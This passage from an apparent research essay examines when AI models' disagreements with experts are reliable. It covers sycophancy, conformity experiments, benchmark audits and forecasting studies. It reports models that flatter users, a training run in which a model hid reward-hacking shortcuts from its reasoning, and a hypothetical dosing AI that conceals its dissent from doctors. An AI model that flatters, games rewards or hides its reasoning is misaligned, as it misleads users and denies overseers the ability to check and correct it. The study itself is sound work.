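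OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started withdrawing it on April 28, three days after the release. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company later explained that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

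Before the release, a few expert testers dissented, saying the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were right, but their objection was vague and they had no data to support it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI relied on those results and released it.

A sycophantic model can produce false dissent as well as agreement with experts. For example, a user who distrusts vaccines may get an answer that is too skeptical of them. This matters when a principal already suspects the experts are wrong and asks the AI to confirm it. A simple precaution is to ask the question neutrally, then twice more in separate conversations, once hinting that the experts are right and once that they are wrong. If the answer changes to match the hint, it is weak evidence about whether the experts are right.

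### Seven wrong peers

Pressure can also come from other people's answers. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. The answer was obvious, but each participant sat with a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer first. Participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the correct answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

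Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar experiment on 12 openly available language models. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and logic, plus a version of Asch's lines drawn in text. Each model first answered alone, and only the questions it got right counted. It then saw the same question in a new conversation, along with the same wrong answer from seven made-up participants. On average, the models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, did so 40.8% of the time, but no other model exceeded 16.9%.

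The models can be compared only loosely with Asch's participants, though they may look more independent. Asch's participants sat in a room with people who could see them disagree, while the models read a list of letters. The models also belong to older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current models.

Soffer and colleagues were mainly interested in whether it mattered who the peers were. They gave the peers different labels, and usually told the model which group it belonged to:

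| Description of the seven peers | Models that adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No description | 13.3% |
| AI assistants, like the model | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own group, "Blue" | 16.4% |
| The other group, "Green" | 4.2% |
| The model's own family | 16.4% |
| Another model family | 6.9% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

The differences for humans and for the model's own family are small enough to be due to chance. The "Blue" and "Green" labels are the most revealing because they contain no information about who is right. Models that were four times as likely to follow one color as the other can't have been responding only to evidence.

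People show the same bias more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite an earlier version of Asch's experiment in which conformity rose to 58% when the actors belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when they belonged to another.

Allies, however, affected models differently than they affect people. When one of the seven peers gave the correct answer but belonged to the same group as the other six, the models conformed about as often as before. When the six wrong peers belonged to the model's group and the correct peer did not, conformity rose to 21.4%. For example, models sided with a wrong AI majority more often if a lone human gave the right answer than if nobody did. This would be a serious weakness in a system where several AI reviewers approve a change, one human objects, and another AI decides whose comments to act on.

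Sycophancy doesn't seem to explain these results. Soffer and colleagues point out that a model trained to please people should follow human majorities most closely, but these models followed other AI systems more. A peer in the conversation also doesn't affect the model's reward. The researchers think the models more likely learned the pattern from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. If so, a developer could eliminate flattery of users and still have a model that gives in to a majority.

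### Which answers a majority can change

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked the same few questions a hundred times, whereas most studies ask a model many questions once each. They wanted to see how the whole distribution of answers moved, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

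The experiment used ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model first filled in each blank 100 times. In a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless." Each model then chose from four options 100 times on its own, and 100 more times after reading that other participants had all picked a particular word. That word was always one the model had chosen less often than the main alternative.

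When both rival words were ones the model had often written unprompted, a single participant raised the less popular word's share by an average of 22 percentage points. Ten participants raised it by 49 points, though most of the increase came from the first five. With ten participants, Gemini 3.8 Flash moved the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, by 33. Models also moved toward words they had never written, as long as the meaning was similar to that of their favorite. If the meaning was very different, the average shift was zero.

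These shifts are much larger than those in Soffer's experiment but less worrying. Either word could reasonably complete the sentence, so a model that switches hasn't made a mistake. The result mainly shows that a majority has the most influence when a model is undecided and almost none when the majority's answer seems clearly wrong to it.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou didn't test factual disputes, but if those work the same way, a model will tend to keep its most radical dissents and give up its mild ones. That would be unfortunate, because the record of human forecasters suggests that mild dissents are more reliable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also warn that someone could move a model far from its original answer in a series of small, plausible steps.

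### Named and secret ballots

Psychologists distinguish *informational* conformity, in which people follow others because the others may know something, from *normative* conformity, in which they do it to be accepted or avoid conflict, whatever they think is true. An AI has good reason to change its answer only in the first case.

To separate them, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, gave six models a question without a correct answer. Each model voted in an imaginary 20-person meeting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several other participants preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone could see how each person had voted. The other participants were equally well informed in both versions,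 so any difference in how the models voted had to come from their votes being visible.

Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 switched about as often either way, but much more often when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six models conformed more under that condition than when told the vote would not affect the review. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't conform even when its colleagues had seen the room and knew its lighting and wall color.

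Going along with the group over a bowl of fruit is harmless, and many people would consider it polite. The models may also just have been predicting how an office worker would vote, since the prompt cast them in that role. But a model that plays an office worker well could bring the same habits to a hospital committee. The performance review is particularly relevant to training, where a model's answers affect its evaluation.

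Bito and colleagues also examined whether the two kinds of conformity involved the same processing inside Llama-3.1-70B. They compared how the model's internal activity changed when they made the ballot public and when they said that the colleagues had seen the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. This result is preliminary and comes from a single model, but if it holds up, a developer might eventually be able to tell which kind of conformity produced an answer.

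### Learning from others or giving in

It can be reasonable for a model to change its answer when others disagree. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes/no question, and six others give the opposite answer. If each of them is right 60% of the time and answered independently, their agreement multiplies the odds in their favor by (0.6/0.4)⁶, or about 11. The model started with odds of 9 to 1 in its own favor, so it should now think the others are slightly more likely to be right. But if all six copied from one source, they count as one opinion. The odds then shift by a factor of only 1.5, and the model should remain about 86% sure.

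An experiment in which every peer is wrong can't show by itself whether a model is too conformist, because the model doesn't know that the researchers invented the peers. Researchers also need to test what happens when the peers are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) did this with four small open models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw answers from six made-up peers and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

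Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When all six peers were wrong in the same way, models that had been right switched to a wrong answer 62.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% in the baseline. When all six were right, models that had been wrong corrected themselves 51.5% of the time, up from 32.7%.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The correct answer already had more support than any other in the baseline, so models had less to gain from hearing it from three more peers. Comparing the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, makes the difference seem much less dramatic. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped it. Their averages hide large differences between the models, too:

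| Model | Right at first, misled by six wrong peers | Wrong at first, corrected by six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen followed its peers almost every time, so its answer after seeing theirs gave an overseer almost no new information. Gemma mostly ignored its peers, whether they were right or wrong. None of the four models was good at judging which peers to believe.

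Titles made the models' answers slightly worse. When Qu and colleagues described one peer in the mixed group as, say, a team leader or research director, models abandoned correct answers 20.6% of the time instead of 15.6%, and corrected wrong ones slightly less often. In a further test, as they gave titles to more of the peers, models more often chose the answer those peers supported, whether or not it was correct. A principal who names the distinguished professors on one side when asking a question may get an answer that reflects their titles.

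Models that switched to a unanimous group's answer also reported slightly less confidence than those that switched after seeing a divided group. This suggests that a majority can change a model's answer without convincing it. A principal can get the two separate estimates that Lewis recommends by asking for the model's answer before mentioning the experts' view and again afterward. If the answer changes, the principal can ask which argument or evidence changed it. The fact that most experts disagree may be a good reason, but it gives the principal no new information.

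### Penalizing what a model writes

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. A model that gives in to the experts in its answer might still mention its doubts in its reasoning. But training can make this reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google unintentionally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during one training run. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

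Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model didn't take fewer of them. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while the model wrote less about them. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Even at the end of the first run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still of some use to an overseer.

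In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an earlier OpenAI paper, which found that models under enough pressure learn to write reasoning that hides their intentions but still take shortcuts.

Dissent may not work the same way as the shortcuts in Google's accident. Those shortcuts still earned reward, so training kept reinforcing them. A model that only answers questions earns no reward for privately disagreeing with experts, so if a developer penalizes its dissents, it may simply learn to give the experts' answer.

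The comparison is closer when a model also acts. Suppose an AI chooses drug doses, and its developer rewards it when patients recover but penalizes it for writing that the guidelines are wrong. If it has found that a lower dose works better for some patients, it earns the most reward by prescribing that dose and justifying it in terms the guidelines allow. The doctors would see a series of routine exceptions and never learn that the AI disagreed with the guidelines. They couldn't check whether it was right, and if it was wrong, they would find out later than they should have.

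Penalizing only a model's final answers may also change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on early results, describes training models in artificial environments with a penalty for admitting a certain kind of cheating in their output. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, which was not penalized. If the same happens with dissent, a developer who penalizes objections in a model's answers can't count on finding them in its reasoning. The environments were much simpler than real training, so it is uncertain how often this happens in practice.

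### Disagreeing too readily

Developers could counter this drift by training a model to stand its ground, but they could easily make it merely stubborn. Gemma resisted wrong peers better than any other model in Qu's experiment, but it was also by far the worst at accepting a correction.

Asking models to reason more carefully had mixed results. In Soffer's experiment, models that explained their reasoning before answering adopted the majority's wrong answer only 6.7% of the time, half the usual rate. Most of the effects of group labels also disappeared. But every majority in that experiment was wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring its peers. Soffer and colleagues note that resisting every peer makes a model more independent without improving its judgment. Qu and colleagues, who included correct majorities, found that explaining the reasoning didn't reliably protect correct answers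 without also preventing some useful corrections. When they asked models to reflect on the conversation and revise their answers if necessary, the models became less likely to change their answers at all.

Both experiments changed only the instructions, so they can't show what happens when a developer trains a model against sycophancy. Training could go wrong in the same way, however, if users or majorities are mistaken in most of the examples, because the model might learn that disagreement itself is rewarded. Rewards can also favor exaggerated dissent if a model gains more from an outlying claim that happens to be right than it loses from a false alarm.

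Too much disagreement makes correct dissents harder to find. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions, an AI that was right 90% of the time was right in 450 of its 1,400 disputes with experts, or 32%. Suppose its developer trains it to be more assertive, and it also objects on 500 questions that both it and the experts used to get right. It still makes the same 450 correct objections, but they are now 24% of 1,900 disputes. The principal has to investigate 500 more false alarms to find them, and may well stop looking.

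A developer can catch this fault by testing a model with both right and wrong majorities and counting how often it changes its answer in each case. A test with only wrong majorities would have ranked Gemma the best of Qu's four models, although Gemma accepted just one correction in twenty.

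## How often AI systems are right when they contradict experts

Tests with invented majorities show how easily a model abandons its answer. A principal also needs to know how often a model that keeps its answer is right. This is the *base rate of contrarian accuracy*, the share of all dissents of a given kind that turn out right, with forgotten failures included in the total. Researchers can estimate it most easily in mathematics and physics, where experts can often check an answer within days, while for forecasts they have to wait for the outcome.

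### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers usually measure a model's knowledge with a *benchmark*, a set of questions with reference answers. An answer that doesn't match the reference answer counts as the model's error, even though the reference answer itself may be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led study, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed the 250 questions on which the benchmark's own grader had rejected every attempt by the model.

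| Benchmark | Reviewed | Defective question or reference answer | Grading mistake | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The reviewers blamed the model in only 5% of these cases, but it wasn't necessarily right in the other 95%. The 95 grading mistakes weren't disagreements. For example, one question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P, with a fourth ball on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading software compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model no credit.

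That leaves 155 cases, and in 143 of them the question or its reference answer was defective. Sometimes the model was right. In a problem about the angles between four stars, the reference solution had the correct formula but an error in the final arithmetic. Another question, about how long an electron takes to reach a detector, offered three options but gave no distance or timing data. The model replied that the information given was not enough to determine the answer, and the reviewer agreed.

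But a defective question doesn't make the model's answer right. The model and the reference can both be wrong, or the question may leave out a convention, so that two answers are equally defensible. Ansari and colleagues report that the model was right in many of these cases but don't say how many, so it could have been right in anything up to 92% of the 155 disagreements.

The reviewers' judgments about whether the model was at fault are fairly reliable. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of those, they disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader. In the other 22, one of the two had blamed the model. Even if the third reviewer had decided all 22 against the model, the model would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases. However, the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which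 may have influenced them.

Two harder benchmarks offer better evidence because specialists repaired the questions where they could. In CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, they found defects in 30 of 50 questions and repaired 29. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score then rose from 61% to 87% under the same grading method, so about two-thirds of its apparent errors disappeared. The specialists could use AI tools to work out the correct answers, but they had to verify the results themselves.

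The audit still overstates the model's accuracy in two ways. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, reviewers saw a question only if the model had failed it five times, whereas a principal usually gets one answer. On the HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, 21% of the model's individual attempts were still wrong. Reviewers also didn't check the 252 questions on which the model matched the reference answer, so the audit couldn't detect any mistakes the model shares with the experts.

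In HLE-Physics, 86 of 202 questions are defective. The exam included only questions that leading models got wrong, which probably contributed to the high rate. A question with a wrong reference answer easily passes that filter, because a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong.

FrontierMath is a set of original math problems that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Its publisher, Epoch AI, rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page described most of the flags as probably valid. After people reviewed the whole set, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These totals don't show how many flags were right, since reviewers may have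 rejected some and found other errors themselves. But the experts' earlier checks had clearly missed most of the errors.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and code, on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong when its answers were compared with solutions that specialists had supplied for the test. The researchers then consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Each corrected answer matched Astra's, bringing its score to 49 out of 50. Astra had therefore been right in all but one of its disagreements with the specialists.

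Without web access, Astra failed three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible to solve. GPT-5.6-Sol had been right to reject the electron question, so when a model claims that a question is flawed, someone has to check whether it has found a real flaw or is making an excuse for failing.

Which model objects also matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved only 27 of the same 50 problems with web access. On the other 23, the specialists were right and DeepSeek's answer was wrong or missing. The disagreement formula implies that an objection from Astra is a good reason to recheck an expert's calculation, but one from DeepSeek usually isn't.

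These results show that good models can catch individual experts' mistakes, which is easier than overturning something a whole field believes. A physicist who makes a mistake in the last line of a calculation, for example, will accept the correction as soon as someone points it out. None of these cases is quite a dissent from expert consensus, because the models hadn't seen the reference answers and most of those answers were the work of one or two people.

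### Two refuted conjectures

An old conjecture comes closer to what a field believes, although mathematicians don't treat it as established until someone proves it. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial functions that move the points of a space. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function never folds or crushes the space around any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial function can then always undo the first.

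Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the general one to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, believed it strongly enough to announce proofs, but each proof had a subtle error. Others proved restricted versions or used computers to confirm the two-dimensional case for polynomials up to degree 100. The field still wasn't certain. In 2017 a Math Stack Exchange user wrote that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate might write down a counterexample.

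The counterexample that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 works in three dimensions and fits in a single social media post. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse can return only one point for each input. The example also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, but the original two-dimensional version is still open.

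Checking the example took only minutes, as the first section described, but it didn't explain why the example works. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Mathematicians could be sure that the AI was right without understanding how anyone might have thought of the example.

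Roytburg reports that a model from OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements the number grows barely faster than n, eventually staying below n raised to any power above 1, such as n^1.01.

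A single arrangement of points can't refute a claim about what happens as the number of points grows, so mathematicians had to follow an argument covering arbitrarily large arrangements. Nine of them, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, published a paper of remarks on the disproof, which Ansari and colleagues cite. Monash Lens gives this result as an example of how models combine ideas from different areas of mathematics. Specialists may have missed it partly because few people know several areas well.

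In both cases people chose the question. Neither is an example of an AI telling its principal, unprompted, that the experts were mistaken.

### The attempts that failed

Two famous refutations can't provide a success rate. The best available denominator comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company published solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), the model had been working on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it produced something publishable on about 9% of them.

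A model that fails to solve a problem hasn't necessarily claimed anything false, so this low success rate doesn't mean the model was usually wrong. A principal would want to know how often the model announced a solution that OpenAI found to be mistaken and left out, but the published totals don't include that. Many solutions to open problems also don't contradict experts, because they prove what experts expected or answer a question on which experts had no view.

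Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many attempts have failed. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI notes that any hobbyist or mathematician can try an AI on one of the many problems Erdős left behind, and that people's methods have been opaque. Its own benchmark fixes this for 68 of the problems by giving each model one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI lists any extra attempts separately and doesn't count them toward the score.

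Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the kind of setup that had worked in mathematics, but the agents fully solved none of them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians spending two days at Harvard grading proofs written by AI. They were willing to accept proofs with minor flaws that the author could easily fix, but the models still earned only a C–. Long proofs take far more work to check by hand than counterexamples, and AI's record on them is worse.

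### Disagreeing with a market price

Researchers can count a model's right and wrong answers more completely in forecasting than in mathematics, because they can ask it about every question in a set and wait for the outcomes. Prediction markets also provide a convenient measure of consensus. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%.

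*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. Each model gave a probability at five points in the life of each of 150 markets on politics, sports, economics, science and finance. The models could search the web for material from before each point but couldn't see the price.

Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the ten, differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. Lee and colleagues report how often it won these disputes but don't define a win. They probably mean that Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome than the price was. For example, if the price is 50% and Claude forecasts 75%, Claude wins when the event happens.

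They also compared *Brier scores*, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Market price | Disputes | Claude won | Expected wins if prices are accurate | Claude's Brier score compared with the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
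| 40–60% | 68 | 80.9% | 40–60% | 48% lower |
| 30–40% or 60–70% | 52 | 65.4% | 30–70% | 17% lower |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 19.8% | Under 10% | 72% higher |

The other 102 disputes were in markets priced at 10–30% or 70–90%, for which Lee and colleagues give no win rate.

When market prices were above 90% or below 10%, Claude won only 19.8% of the disputes in which it differed from the price by more than 20 points, so a principal who took its side would usually have been wrong. But in each of these disputes, Claude gave an upset a higher probability than the market did. If the prices were accurate, upsets would happen less than 10% of the time, and in the cases Claude picked out they happened about twice as often as that.

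Suppose a market prices an event at 5%, Claude forecasts 60%, and events like this happen 20% of the time. Claude's forecast is much further from the truth than the market's price. But someone who knew Claude's record would raise their estimate from 5% to 20% after hearing its forecast. The short seller in the earlier fraud example was in a similar position.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The same market can appear up to five times, so the 16 wins in nearly certain markets could come from as few as four upsets. Also, in 73% of the study's markets, the event did not happen. If that was also true of the evenly balanced markets, a forecaster who always leaned toward "no" would have won nearly three-quarters of those disputes without knowing anything about the events.

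Claude's searches may also have revealed outcomes, because Lee and colleagues ran them after the events and relied on filtering pages by date. Their results suggest this didn't happen often. Claude's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after a market opened and 83% higher just before it closed. If Claude had regularly found the outcome online, it should have done well at both points. GPT-5.2 also beat the early prices without web search.

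Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices are easier to beat because few people have traded yet. Half the markets they used attracted no more than about $35,000 in trades in total. The price in a market that opened yesterday may reflect little more than a few people's guesses, so an AI that disagrees with it is hardly contradicting a consensus. Results also varied by subject, with Claude beating the price overall in sports and economics but doing worse in science, politics and especially finance.

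### How much weight a forecast earns

A win rate shows who was closer to the outcome, but a principal also has to decide how far to move toward the AI. Researchers can estimate this by blending the two forecasts:

blend = w × AI's forecast + (1 − w) × market price

If the price is 40%, the AI's forecast is 70% and w is one third, the blend is 50%. The value of w that gives the best Brier score on past questions shows how much the AI adds to the price. It depends on three numbers: the AI's Brier score (A), the market's (M), and the average squared gap between their forecasts (D). The blend's score is wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D, and it is lowest when:

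w = 1/2 − (A − M) / (2D)

If this is negative, the best weight is zero. An AI that is less accurate than the market can therefore still improve on the market's forecast when the two are combined, as long as its Brier score is worse by less than D. A forecaster who adds random errors to the market price scores exactly D worse than the market, so the best weight is zero.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that blending market prices with forecasts from an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater was more accurate than using the prices alone. In this system, ten agents based on a language model research each question separately, and another agent investigates where they disagree. A final step moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. On 1,610 questions from 322 actively traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price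 scored 0.111, where lower is better. The best blend gave the system a weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106. The weight is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, reached a less favorable result with newer models. To prevent leaks, they recorded search results every two days while the markets were open, starting in September 2026, and later showed the models these recordings. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all did worse than the market price on 144 questions. When the researchers blended the four models' average with the price, a weight of 0.5 on the models gave a score of 0.205 and a weight of 0.2 gave 0.200, while the price alone scored 0.199.

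Tao and colleagues chose these weights in advance, so a smaller one might have helped. The formula makes it possible to work out the best weight from their scores, and to compare the two studies directly:

| | AIA Forecaster | ForecastGym, average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| AI's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.224 |
| Market's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.199 |
| How much worse the AI was | 0.015 | 0.025 |
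| Average squared gap between AI and price | about 0.045 | about 0.026 |
| Best weight for the AI | 0.33 | close to 0 |

The ForecastGym models stayed closer to the market price than Bridgewater's system did, but their accuracy suffered more when they differed from it. Most of the difference between their forecasts and the price was error.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference. Tao and colleagues excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, which should have helped the AI, since models in TimeSeek did best in uncertain markets. Subject matter doesn't explain it either. Alur and colleagues left out sports, which made up much of ForecastGym, but the ForecastGym models were nearly as accurate as the market price on ordinary sports bets and fell behind mainly on everything else.

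A more likely explanation is that Bridgewater's system found better information. Its agents chose their own searches and followed up on what they learned, while the ForecastGym models read text from a few searches that another model had planned. Tao and colleagues asked Gemini to diagnose the cases where the models did much worse than the price. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models hadn't seen as to information they had misread. However, Gemini had access to the outcomes, and hindsight can make a missing fact look more important than it was.

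Leaks may also have helped Bridgewater's system, because Alur and colleagues ran their searches after the events. They estimate that only 1.65% of the search results contained later information, and on another benchmark, removing every suspicious case hardly changed the score. But Tao and colleagues found much worse leaks when they repeated searches for 60 of their own questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the results all but stated the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search provider. Gemini scored 0.080 with one provider's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with results recorded live. Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 64 open markets, where leaks were impossible. It scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but with so few markets the difference could easily be luck.

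Prices may also have become harder to beat. If traders now consult the same models, prices already reflect much of the information in those models' forecasts. Alur and colleagues expected something like this in financial markets, but neither study tested it. ForecastGym also has only 144 questions, so chance could explain part of the difference.

Stronger models might do better. ForecastGym is the newest of these comparisons, but it didn't include the most capable models already available, such as GPT-6 Astra. Tao and colleagues added GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had resolved. It scored slightly better than the other four models but was still less accurate than the market price. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, also found that 15 models working without web search were much less accurate than a play-money market. Some of the large models' apparent foresight on older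 questions was probably memory, since the gap between the large and small models was 36% on all the questions but only 9% on those resolved after every model's training data ended.

### When the model knows the price

Horváth and colleagues found that dissenting votes on interest-rate committees predict where the committee will move next. Tao and colleagues similarly tested their models by simulating trades. Whenever a model's forecast differed from the market price by more than five points, they bought $1 worth of the side it favored and sold at the next collection date, usually two days later. All four models lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar after trading costs, though one model's loss could have been due to chance. Prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts, so the forecasts were not early signs of where the market was heading.

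In that test and in TimeSeek, the models made their forecasts without seeing the price, so they didn't know the consensus they were disagreeing with. Tao and colleagues also ran a version in which Gemini saw the price before answering, which is the closest any of these studies comes to dissent in the strict sense. Seeing the price reduced Gemini's disagreement with it by about half and improved Gemini's Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the price's. Gemini would have done better on average by repeating the price.

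This result comes from one fairly small model and 144 questions, but it suggests that a principal shouldn't assume an AI has good reasons just because it knows the consensus and still disagrees.

### What makes an AI more likely to be right

How often an AI is right when it contradicts experts depends heavily on the field, mainly because of where the relevant information is. In a physics calculation, everything the model needs is in the question or the published literature, whereas forecasts often depend on facts that a web search won't find. For one album, every search provider that Tao and colleagues used returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. Some traders probably had sales or streaming data that the models didn't. In medicine, too, a physician may know something about the patient that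 isn't in the scan.

The strength of the consensus matters partly for the same reason. A market price of 99% usually means that someone knows something, and an AI that disagrees but can't explain what it knows that they don't is probably missing that information. But a strong consensus calls for less caution when experts hold it out of habit. Failed searches for a counterexample can't prove that none exists, so confidence in an unproved conjecture is weaker evidence than equal confidence in a theorem. A principal should ask what the experts' confidence is based on before treating it like a market price of 99%.

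Checkable work matters most because it can make the AI's record irrelevant, as it did with the Jacobian conjecture. Checking also changes which claims become public. A mathematician who asks an AI for a counterexample can test each candidate and discard the failures before announcing anything, so the checkable claims that become public will look more reliable than the models that produced them.

When an AI's forecast differs from a market's, a principal can partly check the AI's reasons by reading its evidence. In one ForecastGym question, about whether a release would get a critics' score above 90, the models raised their forecasts sharply once such scores appeared online, while the market stayed below 50%. The models were right, and a principal could have confirmed the reason by opening the page. Another question was about whether the Panama Canal would have more than 225 ships in a week,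 when its limits allowed at most 226. Three of the models had read about this limit and still gave the event a chance of between 43% and 60%, while the market gave it 6%. Anyone who read the models' evidence could have seen that it made the event unlikely.

An AI's record against market prices doesn't carry over directly to disputes with experts. Prices reflect how much money people are willing to bet, and anyone can trade, whether or not they know the subject. On 76 market questions in the study by Alur and colleagues, where lower scores are better, the price scored 0.097 and Bridgewater's system scored 0.085 without seeing the price. *Superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, did better than both, at 0.074. In other fields, experts may be easier to beat than a market, especially where nobody profits from correcting them. A principal therefore needs a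 record of the AI's disputes with the experts in question.

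## How to reward dissent before the outcome is known

A record of an AI's disputes with experts is informative only if the AI reports what it has concluded, and training can change what it reports. Graders who can't check an answer tend to reward agreement, which encourages sycophancy. Developers can avoid this by rewarding forecasts according to what happens, but many disputes take years to resolve, so developers need another basis for rewards in the meantime.

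### Scoring the gain over the experts

A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts so that honest reporting earns the best expected score. The Brier score is one such rule. Another is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. To measure what an AI adds to expert opinion, a principal can subtract the experts' score from the AI's:

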